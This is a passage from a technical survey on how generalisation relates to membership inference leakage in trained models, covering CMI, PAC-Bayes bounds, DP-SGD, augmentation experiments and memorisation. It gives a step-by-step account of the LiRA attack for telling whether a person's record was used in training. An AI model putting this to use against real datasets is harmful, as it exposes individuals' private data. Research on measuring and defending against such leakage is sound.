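Max-information concerns the training set as a whole. Steinke and Zakynthinou proposed conditional mutual information (CMI), a measure closer to membership inference. In their setup, $n$ pairs of records are drawn from the population, and a fair coin toss for each pair decides which of the two goes into the training set. An observer then sees all $2n$ records and the trained model. CMI is the amount of information the model gives the observer about the coin tosses, and it ranges from zero to $n$ bits. A model that completely reveals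 100 of its training records, and nothing about the rest, has a CMI of 100 bits.

Ordinary mutual information measures how much the model reveals about the training data when nothing about the data is known beforehand, and for continuous data a single record can contribute infinite information. Conditioning on the pairs limits each record's contribution to one bit.

For a loss between 0 and 1, CMI limits the average gap:

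$$|R_{\mathrm{gen}}|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{CMI}}{n}},$$

where CMI is in natural units, about 0.69 per bit. If a model trained on 10,000 patients reveals 100 of them completely, the limit is about 0.12. Differential privacy with $\delta=0$ keeps CMI below $n\varepsilon^2/2$, so this route gives a limit of ε on the average gap, which is looser than the caps above. Its advantage is breadth, since it also covers methods with no privacy guarantee, such as those whose output depends on only a few of the training records.

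A model with little CMI per record has a small average gap and also resists membership attacks on its training set as a whole. Liu and colleagues prove that, when $n$ is large and CMI is small compared with $n$, an attack that labels at least, say, 30% of the training records as members must also label nearly 30% of fresh records as members, with almost the same probability.

A small generalisation gap doesn't imply a low CMI. The average blood pressure of 10,000 patients has a negligible gap, but its CMI is at the maximum because an observer with all 20,000 candidate values and unlimited computing power could find the one selection that gives this average. CMI is also an average over training runs, so the procedure that overfits completely once in 100 runs has a CMI of about 1% of the maximum. For this reason, Steinke and Zakynthinou say that their framework can't give high-probability guarantees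 and suggest something like max-information for that purpose.

### Certified errors for real networks

To get numerical guarantees for deep networks, Lampert and colleagues used max-information in a PAC-Bayes bound ("probably approximately correct", plus a Bayesian prior). These bounds apply to models drawn at random from a distribution. The developer fixes one distribution over networks, the prior $\pi$, then uses the training data to choose another, $\rho$. The further $\rho$ is from $\pi$, the weaker the guarantee. Normally the developer must choose the prior without seeing the training data, and for a large network, a prior chosen this way is so far from any good solution that the bound is uninformative.

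Dziugaite and Roy showed in 2018 that a developer may learn the prior from the training data itself, if the learning is differentially private. The price is an extra penalty, and max-information measures it. With probability at least $1-2\beta$,

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat R\,\|\,R)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\kappa+\ln(2\sqrt n/\beta)}{n}.$$

Here $\hat R$ is the training error, $R$ is the error on new data, and $\mathrm{kl}$ is the KL divergence between Bernoulli distributions with those means. Given $\hat R$, one can solve numerically for the largest $R$ that satisfies the inequality. If the developer uses the privately trained network as is, $\rho=\pi$ and the first term is zero.

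Lampert and colleagues trained networks with DP-SGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used the Rényi version of their theorem, and each certified error holds with 95% confidence:

| Dataset | Parameters | Training error | Certified limit on error for new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.2 million | 0.164 | 0.248 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9,946 | 0.705 | 0.780 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.9 million | 0.748 | 0.797 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.2 million | 0.782 | 0.848 |

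To the researchers' knowledge, these are the first meaningful bounds for networks of this size that require neither compressing the network nor setting aside part of the data. The formula does not include the number of parameters, so making the network bigger does not directly loosen the bounds.

But these networks are inaccurate. Random guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90%, and the largest network classifies only 22% of its own training photographs correctly. Ordinary training brings the error of a network like the MNIST one below 2%. These experiments used noise multipliers from 10 to 100, compared with 4 in Abadi's example. By the formula for $\delta=0$, the MNIST network's max-information of 1,224 corresponds to an ε of about 0.4.

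A gap this small is easier to guarantee when a network has learned little, and a classifier that does not use its training data has no gap.

Further training without privacy, starting from the private prior, lowers the certified error somewhat, to 0.233 on MNIST and 0.757 for the largest CIFAR-10 network. If the prior is chosen without looking at the data, the certified error on MNIST is 0.325, and the two larger CIFAR-10 networks get no guarantee.

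A hospital that only wants to know its network's error can estimate it much more easily with a test set. If it holds 10,000 records out of training, Hoeffding's inequality certifies the error to within about 0.012 at 95% confidence, however the hospital trained the network. A test set can also show that a network did not overfit, but the PAC-Bayes result is useful for explaining why, which a test set can't do. Lampert and colleagues warn against using their bounds as a guide for practitioners, because a guarantee that covers every possible population is necessarily conservative.

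Their general theorems also cover the settings in which companies train large private models, and they give VaultGemma, a Google language model from 2025, as an example. The largest network they certified is far smaller than VaultGemma. A certificate for a language model would also need a bounded substitute for cross-entropy, since the theorem assumes a loss between 0 and 1.

### Measured gaps and the cost in accuracy

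Networks trained with weaker privacy can be much more accurate than the certified ones and still have small gaps. Kulynych and colleagues trained image classifiers on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and reported accuracy separately for blond and non-blond men and women. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of about 163,000 training photographs. "Balanced" in the table means that the algorithm sampled photographs from small groups more often, and the overall figures weight the four groups by size:

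| Training method | Everyone: training | Everyone: test | Blond men: training | Blond men: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 96% | 99% | 42% |
| Ordinary, balanced | 100% | 95% | 100% | 38% |
| DP-SGD | 95% | 95% | 41% | 29% |
| DP-SGD, balanced | 90% | 91% | 96% | 85% |

Overall, DP-SGD removed the generalisation gap with almost no loss of accuracy. For blond men, it cut the gap from 57 percentage points to 12, but it did so by lowering accuracy on their training photographs, and their test accuracy fell too. Clipping and noise limit how much any one photograph can affect the network, so a group with few photographs has little influence on it.

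Balanced sampling gave the group more influence. Training accuracy for blond men rose to 96%, and because the gap stayed small, test accuracy rose to 85%. The same sampling did nothing useful without privacy, since the ordinary network already fitted nearly all of its training photographs. (With only 180 blond men in the test data, these test accuracies could be off by several points.)

In comparisons on CelebA at ε between 2 and 12, balanced sampling narrowed the difference between groups by 40 to 60 points but lowered overall test accuracy by around 8 points. On a dataset of wildlife photographs with some very small groups, overall accuracy fell sharply. Balanced sampling also weakens the privacy guarantee, which depends on the highest probability of sampling any record.

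The theory does not explain why gaps are this small at such budgets. At $\varepsilon=2$, the cap on the average gap is 0.76, and the max-information limit is 0.5 even with unlimited data. The direction of the effect is consistent with the theory, since Kulynych and colleagues found that the gap for the worst-off group grew as they weakened the privacy guarantee.

Differentially private training can also lower overall accuracy at privacy budgets below 1, where the generalisation guarantees start to become informative. On census records, a logistic regression predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 was 83.6% accurate with ordinary training and 80.2% accurate with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon\approx0.66$. Always predicting the lower income would be about 75% accurate, so DP-SGD removed roughly two fifths of the model's improvement over that baseline.

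## Experiments that change the gap and measure leakage

Developers can shrink a generalisation gap without adding noise for privacy, for example by randomly distorting training photographs or stopping training early. If the gap drives leakage, these methods should also make membership inference harder. Comparing models trained on different datasets can't show whether it does, because such models differ in many other ways, as Shokri's shopping and location models did. A better experiment keeps the data and network architecture fixed, changes only the training method, and runs a strong attack on every network.

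Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, ran such an experiment with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, and the CIFAR photographs. They trained each network on 30,000 of the 60,000 photographs, attacked it with LiRA, and recorded the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker who tests all 60,000 photographs wrongly identifies 30 non-members as members, and random guessing would correctly identify 30 members.

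### Augmentation and early stopping

Augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of each photograph. Cropping shifts the frame, mirroring flips the picture left to right, and cutout blanks out a patch. The "CIFAR policy" is a published mix of alterations designed for these photographs. The gaps below are in percentage points.

| Augmentation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | Members found |
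|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76.55% | 23.5 | 19.56% |
| Cutout | 99.2% | 76.49% | 22.7 | 9.95% |
| Cutout and mirroring | 98.9% | 81.43% | 17.5 | 4.61% |
| Mirroring | 98.75% | 72.59% | 26.2 | 4.52% |
| CIFAR policy | 99.4% | 80.75% | 18.7 | 2.91% |
| Cropping | 95.75% | 84.26% | 11.5 | 0.73% |
| Cropping and cutout | 96.81% | 85.29% | 11.5 | 0.63% |
| Cropping, cutout and mirroring | 95.35% | 84.16% | 11.2 | 0.54% |
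| Cropping and mirroring | 92.93% | 82.43% | 10.5 | 0.33% |
| All techniques | 94.94% | 89.15% | 5.8 | 0.18% |

Using every augmentation technique cut the share of members the attacker found by a factor of about 100 and raised test accuracy by almost 13 percentage points. Out of 30,000 members, the attacker found about 5,900 without augmentation and 54 with every technique. If members and non-members are equally common, 99.5% of the examples the attacker labelled as members were members without augmentation, compared with 64% with every technique.

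Rahmani and colleagues also saved one network at six points during training and attacked each version:

| Step | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | Members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 67.4% | 8.5 | 0.10% |
| 2 | 86.0% | 68.3% | 17.7 | 0.16% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 72.3% | 21.3 | 4.60% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 73.2% | 24.2 | 8.31% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 75.7% | 24.1 | 14.63% |
| 6 | 100% | 76.8% | 23.2 | 18.28% |

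At step 1 the attack does no better than guessing, but stopping early enough to reduce leakage meaningfully also makes the network less accurate. At step 2 it is 8.5 points less accurate on new photographs than the finished network. In *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked individual records in a similar experiment. On complex data such as CIFAR-10, more than 70% of the records that were vulnerable after 400 passes through the data were already vulnerable by pass 150.

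Rahmani and colleagues then attacked more than 1,000 ResNet-18 networks that shared the same training photographs. Leakage rose clearly with the accuracy gap. Test accuracy alone was a poor guide to leakage, which differed by up to a factor of 100 between networks that were equally accurate on new photographs. Carlini and colleagues had earlier found that more accurate models tend to leak more. Rahmani and colleagues suspect this was because those models had trained on different sets of photographs, some harder than others. Their own results partly support Carlini's finding, though, because among networks with the same gap, the ones with higher test accuracy tended to leak more.

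### Networks with the same gap

At a fixed gap, higher test accuracy means higher training accuracy, so the extra leakage may come from fitting the training photographs more completely. Several pairs in the two tables fit this explanation. Compared with no augmentation, cutout barely changed the gap or the test accuracy, yet it halved the share of members found. Mirroring alone gave a wider gap than no augmentation (26 points against 23) but leaked less than a quarter as much. Between steps 4 and 6, the gap narrowed by a point while leakage more than doubled. The most extreme pair is step 2 and the network trained with cutout and mirroring. Both have gaps of about 17.5 points, but the attacker finds 0.16% of members in one and 4.61% in the other, a factor of 29. This is well above the factor of ten that Rahmani and colleagues report for networks with equal gaps in their larger collection.

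In all these comparisons, the network with higher training accuracy leaks more. A likely reason is that the last photographs a network learns are the hard ones, which are also the most exposed to LiRA. But training accuracy doesn't fully explain leakage either. The network at step 3 and the one trained with every technique both classify about 94% of their training photographs correctly, yet the attacker finds 4.6% of members in the first and 0.18% in the second. These two networks do have different generalisation gaps, 21 points for the first and 6 for the second.

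Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since the tables give a single figure for each method and no spread over repeated runs. The mirroring result looks especially unreliable, because mirroring alone lowered test accuracy by 4 points, although it normally helps photograph classifiers and raised test accuracy by 5 points when added to cutout.

*A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (Brown, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) introduces NLSVDNet, a network with a final linear layer and earlier layers that preserve the length of the input vector. During training, a second network learns to reconstruct the input from the earlier layers' output. To compare leakage at equal gaps, the researchers chose the width of an ordinary convolutional network so that its gap on CIFAR-10 would equal NLSVDNet's. They then attacked 25 networks of each kind using LiRA with 128 shadow models.

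| Network | Test accuracy | Gap | Member scored above non-member | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLSVDNet | 72.5% | 15.6 | 63.5% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 67.1% | 15.6 | 69.6% | 1.4% |
| NLSVDNet design, ordinary training | 68.7% | 26.5 | 73.6% | 3.0% |

At the same gap, the ordinary network leaks more than four times as much as NLSVDNet at low false positive rates. This time the network with higher training accuracy leaks less, since NLSVDNet fits 88% of its training photographs and the ordinary network fits 83%. The comparison doesn't identify the cause, because NLSVDNet differs from the ordinary network in its architecture, its loss function and its reconstruction task. The third row keeps the architecture and changes the training, but the gap also grows by 11 points, so it can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect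 of the gap.

### What augmentation does to the attacker

LiRA needs shadow models that behave like the target, and augmentation makes the target harder to imitate. Rahmani and colleagues tested this by giving the attacker the target's training recipe. Training the shadow models with that recipe made the attack up to five times as successful against a network trained with the CIFAR policy, but less successful against the network trained with every technique. The researchers suggest that so much randomness prevents the attacker from reproducing what the target saw, and that augmentation also reduces the difference between easy and hard photographs, which LiRA relies on.

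A less reassuring interpretation is that knowing the recipe hurts because the attack uses it badly, and that a better attack might find more than 0.18% of members.

Early experiments seemed to show that augmentation gave good protection, until Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?*, changed what the attacker measures. An augmented network learns to fit the altered copies of a photograph, so its loss on the original is only part of the evidence that the photograph was used in training. Yu and colleagues assumed that training picks parameters at random, favouring those with low training loss, in the same form as the "maximum entropy" algorithms described earlier. Under that assumption, they proved that the best attack depends on the sum of the losses over all the copies.

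Their simplest attack therefore computes the loss on each altered copy, averages the results and applies a cut-off. A more elaborate version trains a small network on the whole set of losses. Against a wide residual network with test accuracy above 95% on CIFAR-10, the new approach was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 61.9% for the best earlier attack. These figures correspond to advantages of about 0.40 and 0.24, although the generalisation gap was the same for both. On some networks trained with augmentation, the new attacks did better than the old ones did on networks trained without it.

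Averaging over altered copies helps the attack only if the network trained on such copies. When Brown and colleagues averaged over flips and shifts to attack networks trained without them, the probability that the attack scored a member above a non-member fell from 59.6% to 55.4%.

Even so, augmentation probably does reduce leakage, and a weaker attack explains only part of the effect. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, the attacker trains 256 shadow models and can approximate the target's architecture and settings. Standard measures against overfitting still weakened LiRA substantially. These included augmentation, dropout (switching off random units during training) and weight decay (penalising large parameters). Starting from a pretrained network weakened the attack further and improved the model's accuracy, but for the photograph datasets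 that comparison also changed the architecture.

### Explanations that still leak

If leakage came only from the gap, a large rise in test accuracy should remove most of the leakage. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested this for an attacker who sees explanations, here mostly maps of how much each part of a photograph influenced the prediction. Better training raised a CIFAR-100 classifier's test accuracy from 45% to 80%. The original classifier got every training photograph right, so the gap fell from 55 points to at most 20.

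The text reports an average fall of only 0.2% in the attack's performance, and concludes that leakage comes mainly from the explanation methods and not from poor generalisation. But the accompanying table gives these true positive rates at 0.1% false positives:

| Explanation method | Large gap | Small gap |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 6.81% | 6.59% |
| VarGrad | 6.68% | 6.23% |
| Integrated Gradients | 16.42% | 15.23% |
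| GradCAM | 6.78% | 5.91% |
| GradCAM++ | 18.0% | 6.12% |
| SHAP | 11.8% | 12.02% |
| LIME | 10.5% | 9.85% |

The average fall is 2.1 percentage points, about ten times the stated figure. Most of it comes from GradCAM++, whose leakage dropped by two thirds. Without that method, the average fall is 0.5 points. The conclusion therefore holds for the other six methods, but GradCAM++ is a clear exception that the paper does not discuss. Elsewhere in the paper, Ben Hmida and colleagues write that leakage correlates strongly with overfitting.

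The design of the attack is a bigger worry, because Ben Hmida and colleagues trained it using a shadow model whose non-members came from a different distribution than its members. When they used the same distribution for both, the attack found at most 0.52% of members on CIFAR-10 for any of these seven methods, compared with up to 10.4% with the mismatch. If the non-members in the final test also differ from the members, the attack may partly be distinguishing types of photograph rather than membership, and closing the gap would not prevent that.

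Another of their results adds to this suspicion. On traffic signs, an attack on explanations from a method called Anchors found 81% of members, and it still found 67% after the researchers trained the classifier with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon=9$. The theorems allow this at such a large $\varepsilon$, but it would be surprising if the effect of single records explained it, since DP-SGD networks usually behave much the same on training and new records.

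In the same study, Ben Hmida and colleagues reduced leakage from explanation maps without changing the classifier or its gap. They clipped the values in the maps, set weak ones to zero and added noise. For a simple map based on the gradient, the share of members found on CIFAR-10 fell from 5.24% to 0.06%. A user who also receives the predicted probabilities could attack those instead.

### More parameters than records

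A model can even leak more as its gap shrinks. *Parameters or Privacy* (Tan, Mason and colleagues, 2022) proves this for linear regression with more parameters than training records. Such a model can fit its $n$ training records perfectly in infinitely many ways, and the standard method picks the solution with the smallest coefficients. An attacker who knows a patient's correct dose can then easily tell who was a member, because the model reproduces every member's dose exactly. The paper therefore studies an attacker who knows the patient's other details and sees the predicted dose, but doesn't know the correct one.

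For a member, the model returns the recorded answer, noise included, so predictions for members vary as much as real answers do. Call that variance $v$. For a new patient, the prediction combines weak traces of many training records, and these traces shrink as the number of parameters $p$ grows. When the data have far more features than the model uses, the formulas of Tan and colleagues simplify for a typical record to

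$$\text{variance for members}=v,\qquad \text{variance for new records}=\frac{v}{p/n-1}.$$

Both sets of predictions follow Gaussian distributions centred on zero. The attacker's problem is then the one that Yeom and colleagues solved for Gaussian errors, with $r=\sqrt{p/n-1}$ as the ratio of standard deviations. The table gives the results, with squared errors as multiples of $v$:

| Parameters per record | Training error | Test error | Best membership advantage |
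|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.11 | 0.48 |
| 101 | 0 | 1.01 | 0.80 |

The gap equals the test error here, so it falls by half while the membership advantage rises from 0 to 0.80. With two parameters per record, predictions for members and for new patients happen to have the same distribution, so they reveal nothing about membership. With more parameters, only the predictions for new patients become less extreme.

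Regularisation does not always reduce membership leakage. Ridge regularisation, which penalises large coefficients, increases leakage when parameters greatly outnumber training records. It pulls all predictions towards zero, but it pulls those for new records more, which makes new records easier to tell apart from training records.

I wouldn't carry these numbers over to a working model, though.

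The test error in the table never drops below 1.00, the error from predicting the average dose for every patient. The same holds in the settings that Tan and colleagues plotted, where noise makes up half the variation in the answers. They did see leakage rise with the number of parameters in three other simulated models, including a simple nonlinear network.

In a follow-up, *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*, Tan, LeJeune and colleagues (2023) trained networks of different widths on photographs, shopping records and translations, and stopped each one when its error on held-out data was lowest. Wider networks were more accurate and leaked more, as the regression result would suggest. But when the researchers stopped the wider networks sooner, so that all widths had the same test error, the wider ones leaked less. Tan and colleagues suggest that large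 networks learn the general structure of the data even faster than they memorise records.

Their theory for logistic regression shows what training does to one record. Let $u$ be the model's output for the record when the developer leaves it out, with positive values favouring the answer $y=1$ and negative values $y=0$. Including the record moves the output to the value $w$ that solves

$$w=u+c\left(y-\frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}\right),$$

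where $c$ depends on the data, the model's size and the regularisation. Take $c=2$ and a correct answer of 1. A record to which the model would have given a probability of 98% hardly moves, but one at 12% rises to about 34%. A smaller $c$ means less leakage. Tan and colleagues also proved that if the ridge penalty stays fixed while parameters per record grow without limit, a simple loss threshold eventually identifies members almost perfectly. Regularisation therefore has to increase with the size of the model.

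This doesn't contradict the earlier ridge result, because the attackers differ. The loss-threshold attacker uses the correct answer, which the model fits less closely under stronger regularisation. The attacker in the 2022 paper doesn't know the answer and uses only the spread of the predictions.

### How much of the leakage the gap explains

Across Rahmani's ten augmentation settings, the rank correlation between the accuracy gap and the share of members found is 0.89, where 1 would mean identical orderings. The correlation for training accuracy is about as high, at 0.90. When the six early-stopping steps are included, the correlations are 0.79 for the gap and 0.88 for training accuracy. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the sixteen networks were chosen to illustrate a point and are not a random sample.

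The gap is less informative about the most exposed records when networks are trained in nearly the same way. Brown and colleagues correlated properties of their NLSVDNet models with LiRA's success. The gap had a correlation of 0.60 with the attack's overall ability to rank members above non-members, but only 0.07 with the share of members it found at a 0.1% false positive rate. Training accuracy had correlations of 0.64 and 0.41 with the same two measures. The networks probably had similar gaps, and the attack found so few members at that false positive rate that chance could hide a real relationship.

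The gap in loss tracks leakage somewhat better than the gap in accuracy. Training accuracy stops changing once a network classifies every training photograph correctly, but training loss can keep falling. In 2023 experiments by Tan and colleagues, leakage kept rising after test error levelled off, because training loss was still falling faster than test loss. Rahmani and colleagues found that leakage had a smoother relationship with the loss gap than with the accuracy gap, but networks with equal loss gaps still differed in leakage by up to a factor of ten.

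None of these experiments changes only the generalisation gap, and it is hard to see how one could. The gap results from training, so an experimenter can change it only by changing how the network learns, which may affect leakage directly. Chen and colleagues came close by changing only the optimiser, from ordinary gradient descent to a method that looks for solutions where small changes in the parameters barely affect the loss. Far fewer records became vulnerable. But that method is designed to improve generalisation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the smaller gap reduced the leakage or whether both came from less memorisation.

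If a developer keeps the dataset and architecture fixed and uses augmentation to cut the gap from 23 points to 6, the drop is good evidence that average leakage has fallen a lot. But a difference of a few points between two networks is only weak evidence about which one leaks more.

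## Records exposed when the average gap is small

Suppose a hospital trains a network on 50,000 records. One patient in a hundred has a history so unusual that the network gets the diagnosis right only if it trained on that patient's record. For everyone else, training on the record makes no difference. The training data contain about 500 unusual patients, so the accuracy gap is 500/50,000, or 0.01. An insurer can find out which histories are unusual by training other networks without them. If the hospital's network diagnoses one of these patients correctly, that patient was in the training data. The insurer can identify the 500 almost without error, but can only guess whether the other 49,500 were in the training data.

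The same gap could instead be spread evenly, with training on each record making the network one percentage point more likely to classify it correctly. An insurer who sees only whether predictions are correct could not then say with confidence that any particular person's record was used in training. On equal numbers of members and non-members, the best attack using only this information is right 50.5% of the time against either network. Its accuracy therefore does not reveal that 500 people are exposed in one of them.

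Carlini and colleagues made this argument against judging attacks by their average accuracy, and showed that the problem arises in practice. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with a test accuracy of 92% and a gap of 8 percentage points. An attack with a single loss cut-off was right 60% of the time, but it could reliably identify only non-members. All of the 1% of photographs with the highest losses were non-members, but only 48% of the 1% with the lowest losses were members, even though the attack ranks these as the most likely members.

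Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting what share of members an attack finds at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less. Differential privacy also limits this share directly. This measure changes which attacks look strong. On CIFAR-10, an older attack that makes confident guesses only about outliers found 2.2% of members at this rate, with an overall accuracy of 53.5%. The loss cut-off was more accurate, at 59.4%, but found none.

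### How the likelihood-ratio attack works

LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack used for many of the results above, compares the target model with models trained with and without the record.

1. The attacker draws random datasets from the population and trains one model on each dataset with the record added, and another without it.
2. For each model, the attacker notes the probability $p$ that it gives to the record's correct answer and converts it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. On this scale the values roughly follow a Gaussian curve, which raw probabilities and cross-entropy losses do not.
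3. The attacker fits one Gaussian to the values from models trained on the record and another to the values from the rest.
4. The attacker queries the target model and converts its probability in the same way.
5. The attacker divides the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second, and answers "member" if the ratio is above a chosen cut-off.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other test based on the same value finds more members at the same false positive rate, provided the curves are accurate. Here are two invented patients, with a standard deviation of 1 for every curve:

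| | Rare case | Ordinary case |
|---|---|---|
| Typical probability without training on the record | 12% | 98.2% |
| Typical probability after training on the record | 88% | 98.9% |
| Probability from the target model | 90% | 99% |
| Likelihood ratio | about 6,500 | about 1.2 |

A loss cut-off would rank the ordinary patient as the more likely member, because the model gives that patient's correct label a probability of 99%, compared with 90% for the rare patient. LiRA determines the rare patient's membership with near certainty but provides almost no evidence either way about the ordinary patient.

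The attacker can use the same models for every record. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 models on random halves of the data, so that each record was used to train 128 of them. They needed the fitted curves because 128 values are too few to measure directly how often a one-in-a-thousand event occurs. A version of the attack that needs less computation uses only models trained without the record and checks whether the target model's probability is unusually high. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack.

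At that rate, the full attack found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100. Giving each photograph its own cut-off raised the CIFAR-10 figure from zero to 1.7%. Rescaling the probabilities and fitting Gaussians raised it to 5.6%, and querying mirrored and shifted copies of each photograph raised it to 8.4%. If members and non-members were equally common, nearly 99% of the CIFAR-10 photographs the attack flagged would be members. That share would fall below half if only 1% of the candidates were members. Even then, a developer could use the scores to find the records most at risk, as *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* also suggests.

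Among CIFAR-10 networks of various designs, those with larger gaps tended to leak more, but Carlini and colleagues found that networks with identical gaps could differ in vulnerability by a factor of 100. Their CIFAR-10 networks were also easier to attack at low false positive rates than their ImageNet network, even though the CIFAR-10 networks had a gap of 10 percentage points and the ImageNet network had a gap of 35.

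To see which records are exposed, the researchers added 1,000 photographs from outside CIFAR-10 to its training data. Correctly labelled photographs of the same kinds of object from another collection were somewhat easier to identify as training data than ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. Pictures of unrelated objects with random labels were easier still, and CIFAR-10 photographs with wrong labels were the easiest.

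### The gap of a single record

LiRA's two curves suggest a definition of the generalisation gap for one record $z$. Let $R$ be the other $n-1$ training records, drawn at random. The gap of $z$ is its average loss when the developer leaves it out, minus its average loss when the developer includes it:

$$g(z)=\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(A_R,z)]-\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(A_{R\cup\{z\}},z)].$$

The average of this per-record gap over the population is the ordinary gap $R_{\mathrm{gen}}$, apart from the negligible effect of training on one record fewer. If the loss is 0 or 1 and no record has a negative gap, an average of 0.01 means that at most 2% of records can have a gap of 0.5 or more. A small average therefore limits how many records are badly exposed, but in a dataset of 50,000 records that limit is still 1,000.

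*Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) measures one person's risk by keeping that person's record fixed in the membership game and redrawing everything else. On the most vulnerable records they found, Ye and colleagues' strongest attack ranked members above non-members up to 98.4% of the time. They chose those records by comparing which attacks succeeded on them, so the figure describes extreme cases.

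For linear regression with Gaussian data, Dorseuil and colleagues worked out what makes a record's gap large. Let $\epsilon_z$ be the record's error under the true relationship, which no amount of data would remove. Let $h$ be its leverage, the measure of how unusual its inputs are that also sets how far training shrinks its loss. With $n$ records and $p$ input variables,

$$g(z)\approx\frac{2\,\epsilon_z^2\,h}{n-p}.$$

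When the developer leaves the record out, its squared error is about $\epsilon_z^2$, and training on the record reduces that error by a fraction of about $2h/(n-p)$. The gap is the product of the error and the fraction. It is therefore larger for an unusual patient with a surprising dose than for an unusual patient whose dose fits the general pattern or a typical patient with a surprising dose.

With $p=20$ and $n-p=1{,}000$, a typical record has a gap of about 0.04, with losses measured in units of the noise variance. A record with ten times the average leverage and an error of three standard deviations has a gap of about 2.8, roughly 70 times as large. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the approximation is too high for such an extreme record.) With ten times as much data, the two gaps fall to about 0.004 and 0.35, so the unusual record is still far more exposed than a typical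 record was in the smaller dataset.

These results start from a known model and a known record. *Connecting Membership Inference Privacy and Generalization through Instance-Wise Measurements*, a 2025 workshop paper, takes a more general approach, deriving a measure of membership privacy for each record and linking it to generalisation bounds using a data-dependent prior over the network's weights. Its motivation is that regularisation changes the risk of some records much more than others, so a developer who sees the average risk fall can't assume that it has fallen for every record.

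### Vulnerable records in networks that barely overfit

Before LiRA, Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for exposed records in networks whose training and test accuracy differed by less than 0.01 (*Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, 2018). Their attacker trains reference models on other data from the same population and uses the models' last-layer outputs to measure how similarly a network represents any two records. The attacker then selects records expected to have fewer than 0.1 similar records in the training data, and checks whether the target model's loss on each one is lower than nearly all the reference models' losses.

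Long and colleagues tested each selected record on 50 networks trained with it and 50 trained without it. With a significance level of 1%, they got these results:

| Data | Records selected | Members found | Non-members accused | Correct accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16 of 20,000 | 591 of 800 | 42 of 800 | 93% |
| Census income | 13 of 20,000 | 34 of 650 | 12 of 650 | 74% |
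| Breast-cancer diagnosis | 5 of 200 | 8 of 250 | 1 of 250 | 89% |

The MNIST result is strong. An average training set of 10,000 images contained eight of the selected ones, which could add at most 0.0008 to the accuracy gap. The test wrongly labelled 5% of non-members as members, instead of the intended 1%, but at a much stricter cut-off it still identified 195 of the 800 members with no false positives. The other two results are much weaker. The cancer figure is based on nine positive predictions in total, and the attack missed about 95% of the members in both of these datasets.

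Longer training exposed a much larger share of the selected members, though it hardly changed the gap. When Long and colleagues trained the MNIST network ten times as long, training accuracy rose from 97% to 99% and test accuracy from 96% to 98%. The share of selected members that the attack found rose from 6% to 74%. The two shares aren't perfectly comparable, because the attack selected 28 images for the shorter training and 16 for the longer.

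Even a record's own gap can understate its exposure, because training on the record can also change the network's predictions for other inputs. For one person in the census data, querying the person's own record never gave a significant result. But when the attacker combined the network's predictions for 15 artificial records chosen for their sensitivity to that person's record, it identified 7 of the 50 networks trained on the record, with no false positives.

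### Do networks have to memorise rare examples?

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a developer often cannot remove these exposed records' influence without losing accuracy. He calls a label memorised if the network predicts it after training on the record but probably would not have predicted it without that record. The amount of memorisation is how much training on the record raises the probability of a correct prediction. This equals the record's gap when the loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for an incorrect one.

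The argument starts from the observation that populations contain many rare kinds of case. Among 50,000 patients, a hospital may see some conditions exactly once. One of these might affect one patient in 50,000, so it will probably appear again in the network's future inputs, and learning from the single example is worthwhile. Another might affect one in ten million, and learning it is almost useless. The two can't be told apart from a single example, so to benefit from learning the first, the network has to memorise the second as well.

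Feldman's theorem puts a price on refusing. If $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest error that any algorithm could achieve, then

$$\text{expected error}\ \ge\ \mathrm{opt}+\tau_1\times(\text{expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong}).$$

Here $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a kind of case, given that it appeared exactly once in the training data. Suppose there are 50,000 kinds of case, with the second most common half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 training records, about 17% are the only example of their kind, and each of these that the model fails to fit lowers its accuracy by about $0.47/50{,}000$. With ten classes, the optimal error is about 15%, and fitting none of these records adds about 7 percentage points.

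If this is right, private training loses some accuracy that better engineering can't recover. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, training on a record can raise the probability of a correct prediction by at most 0.05, which rules out memorising it. Feldman points out that accuracy drops mainly for rare groups, as it did for blond men in the CelebA experiments.

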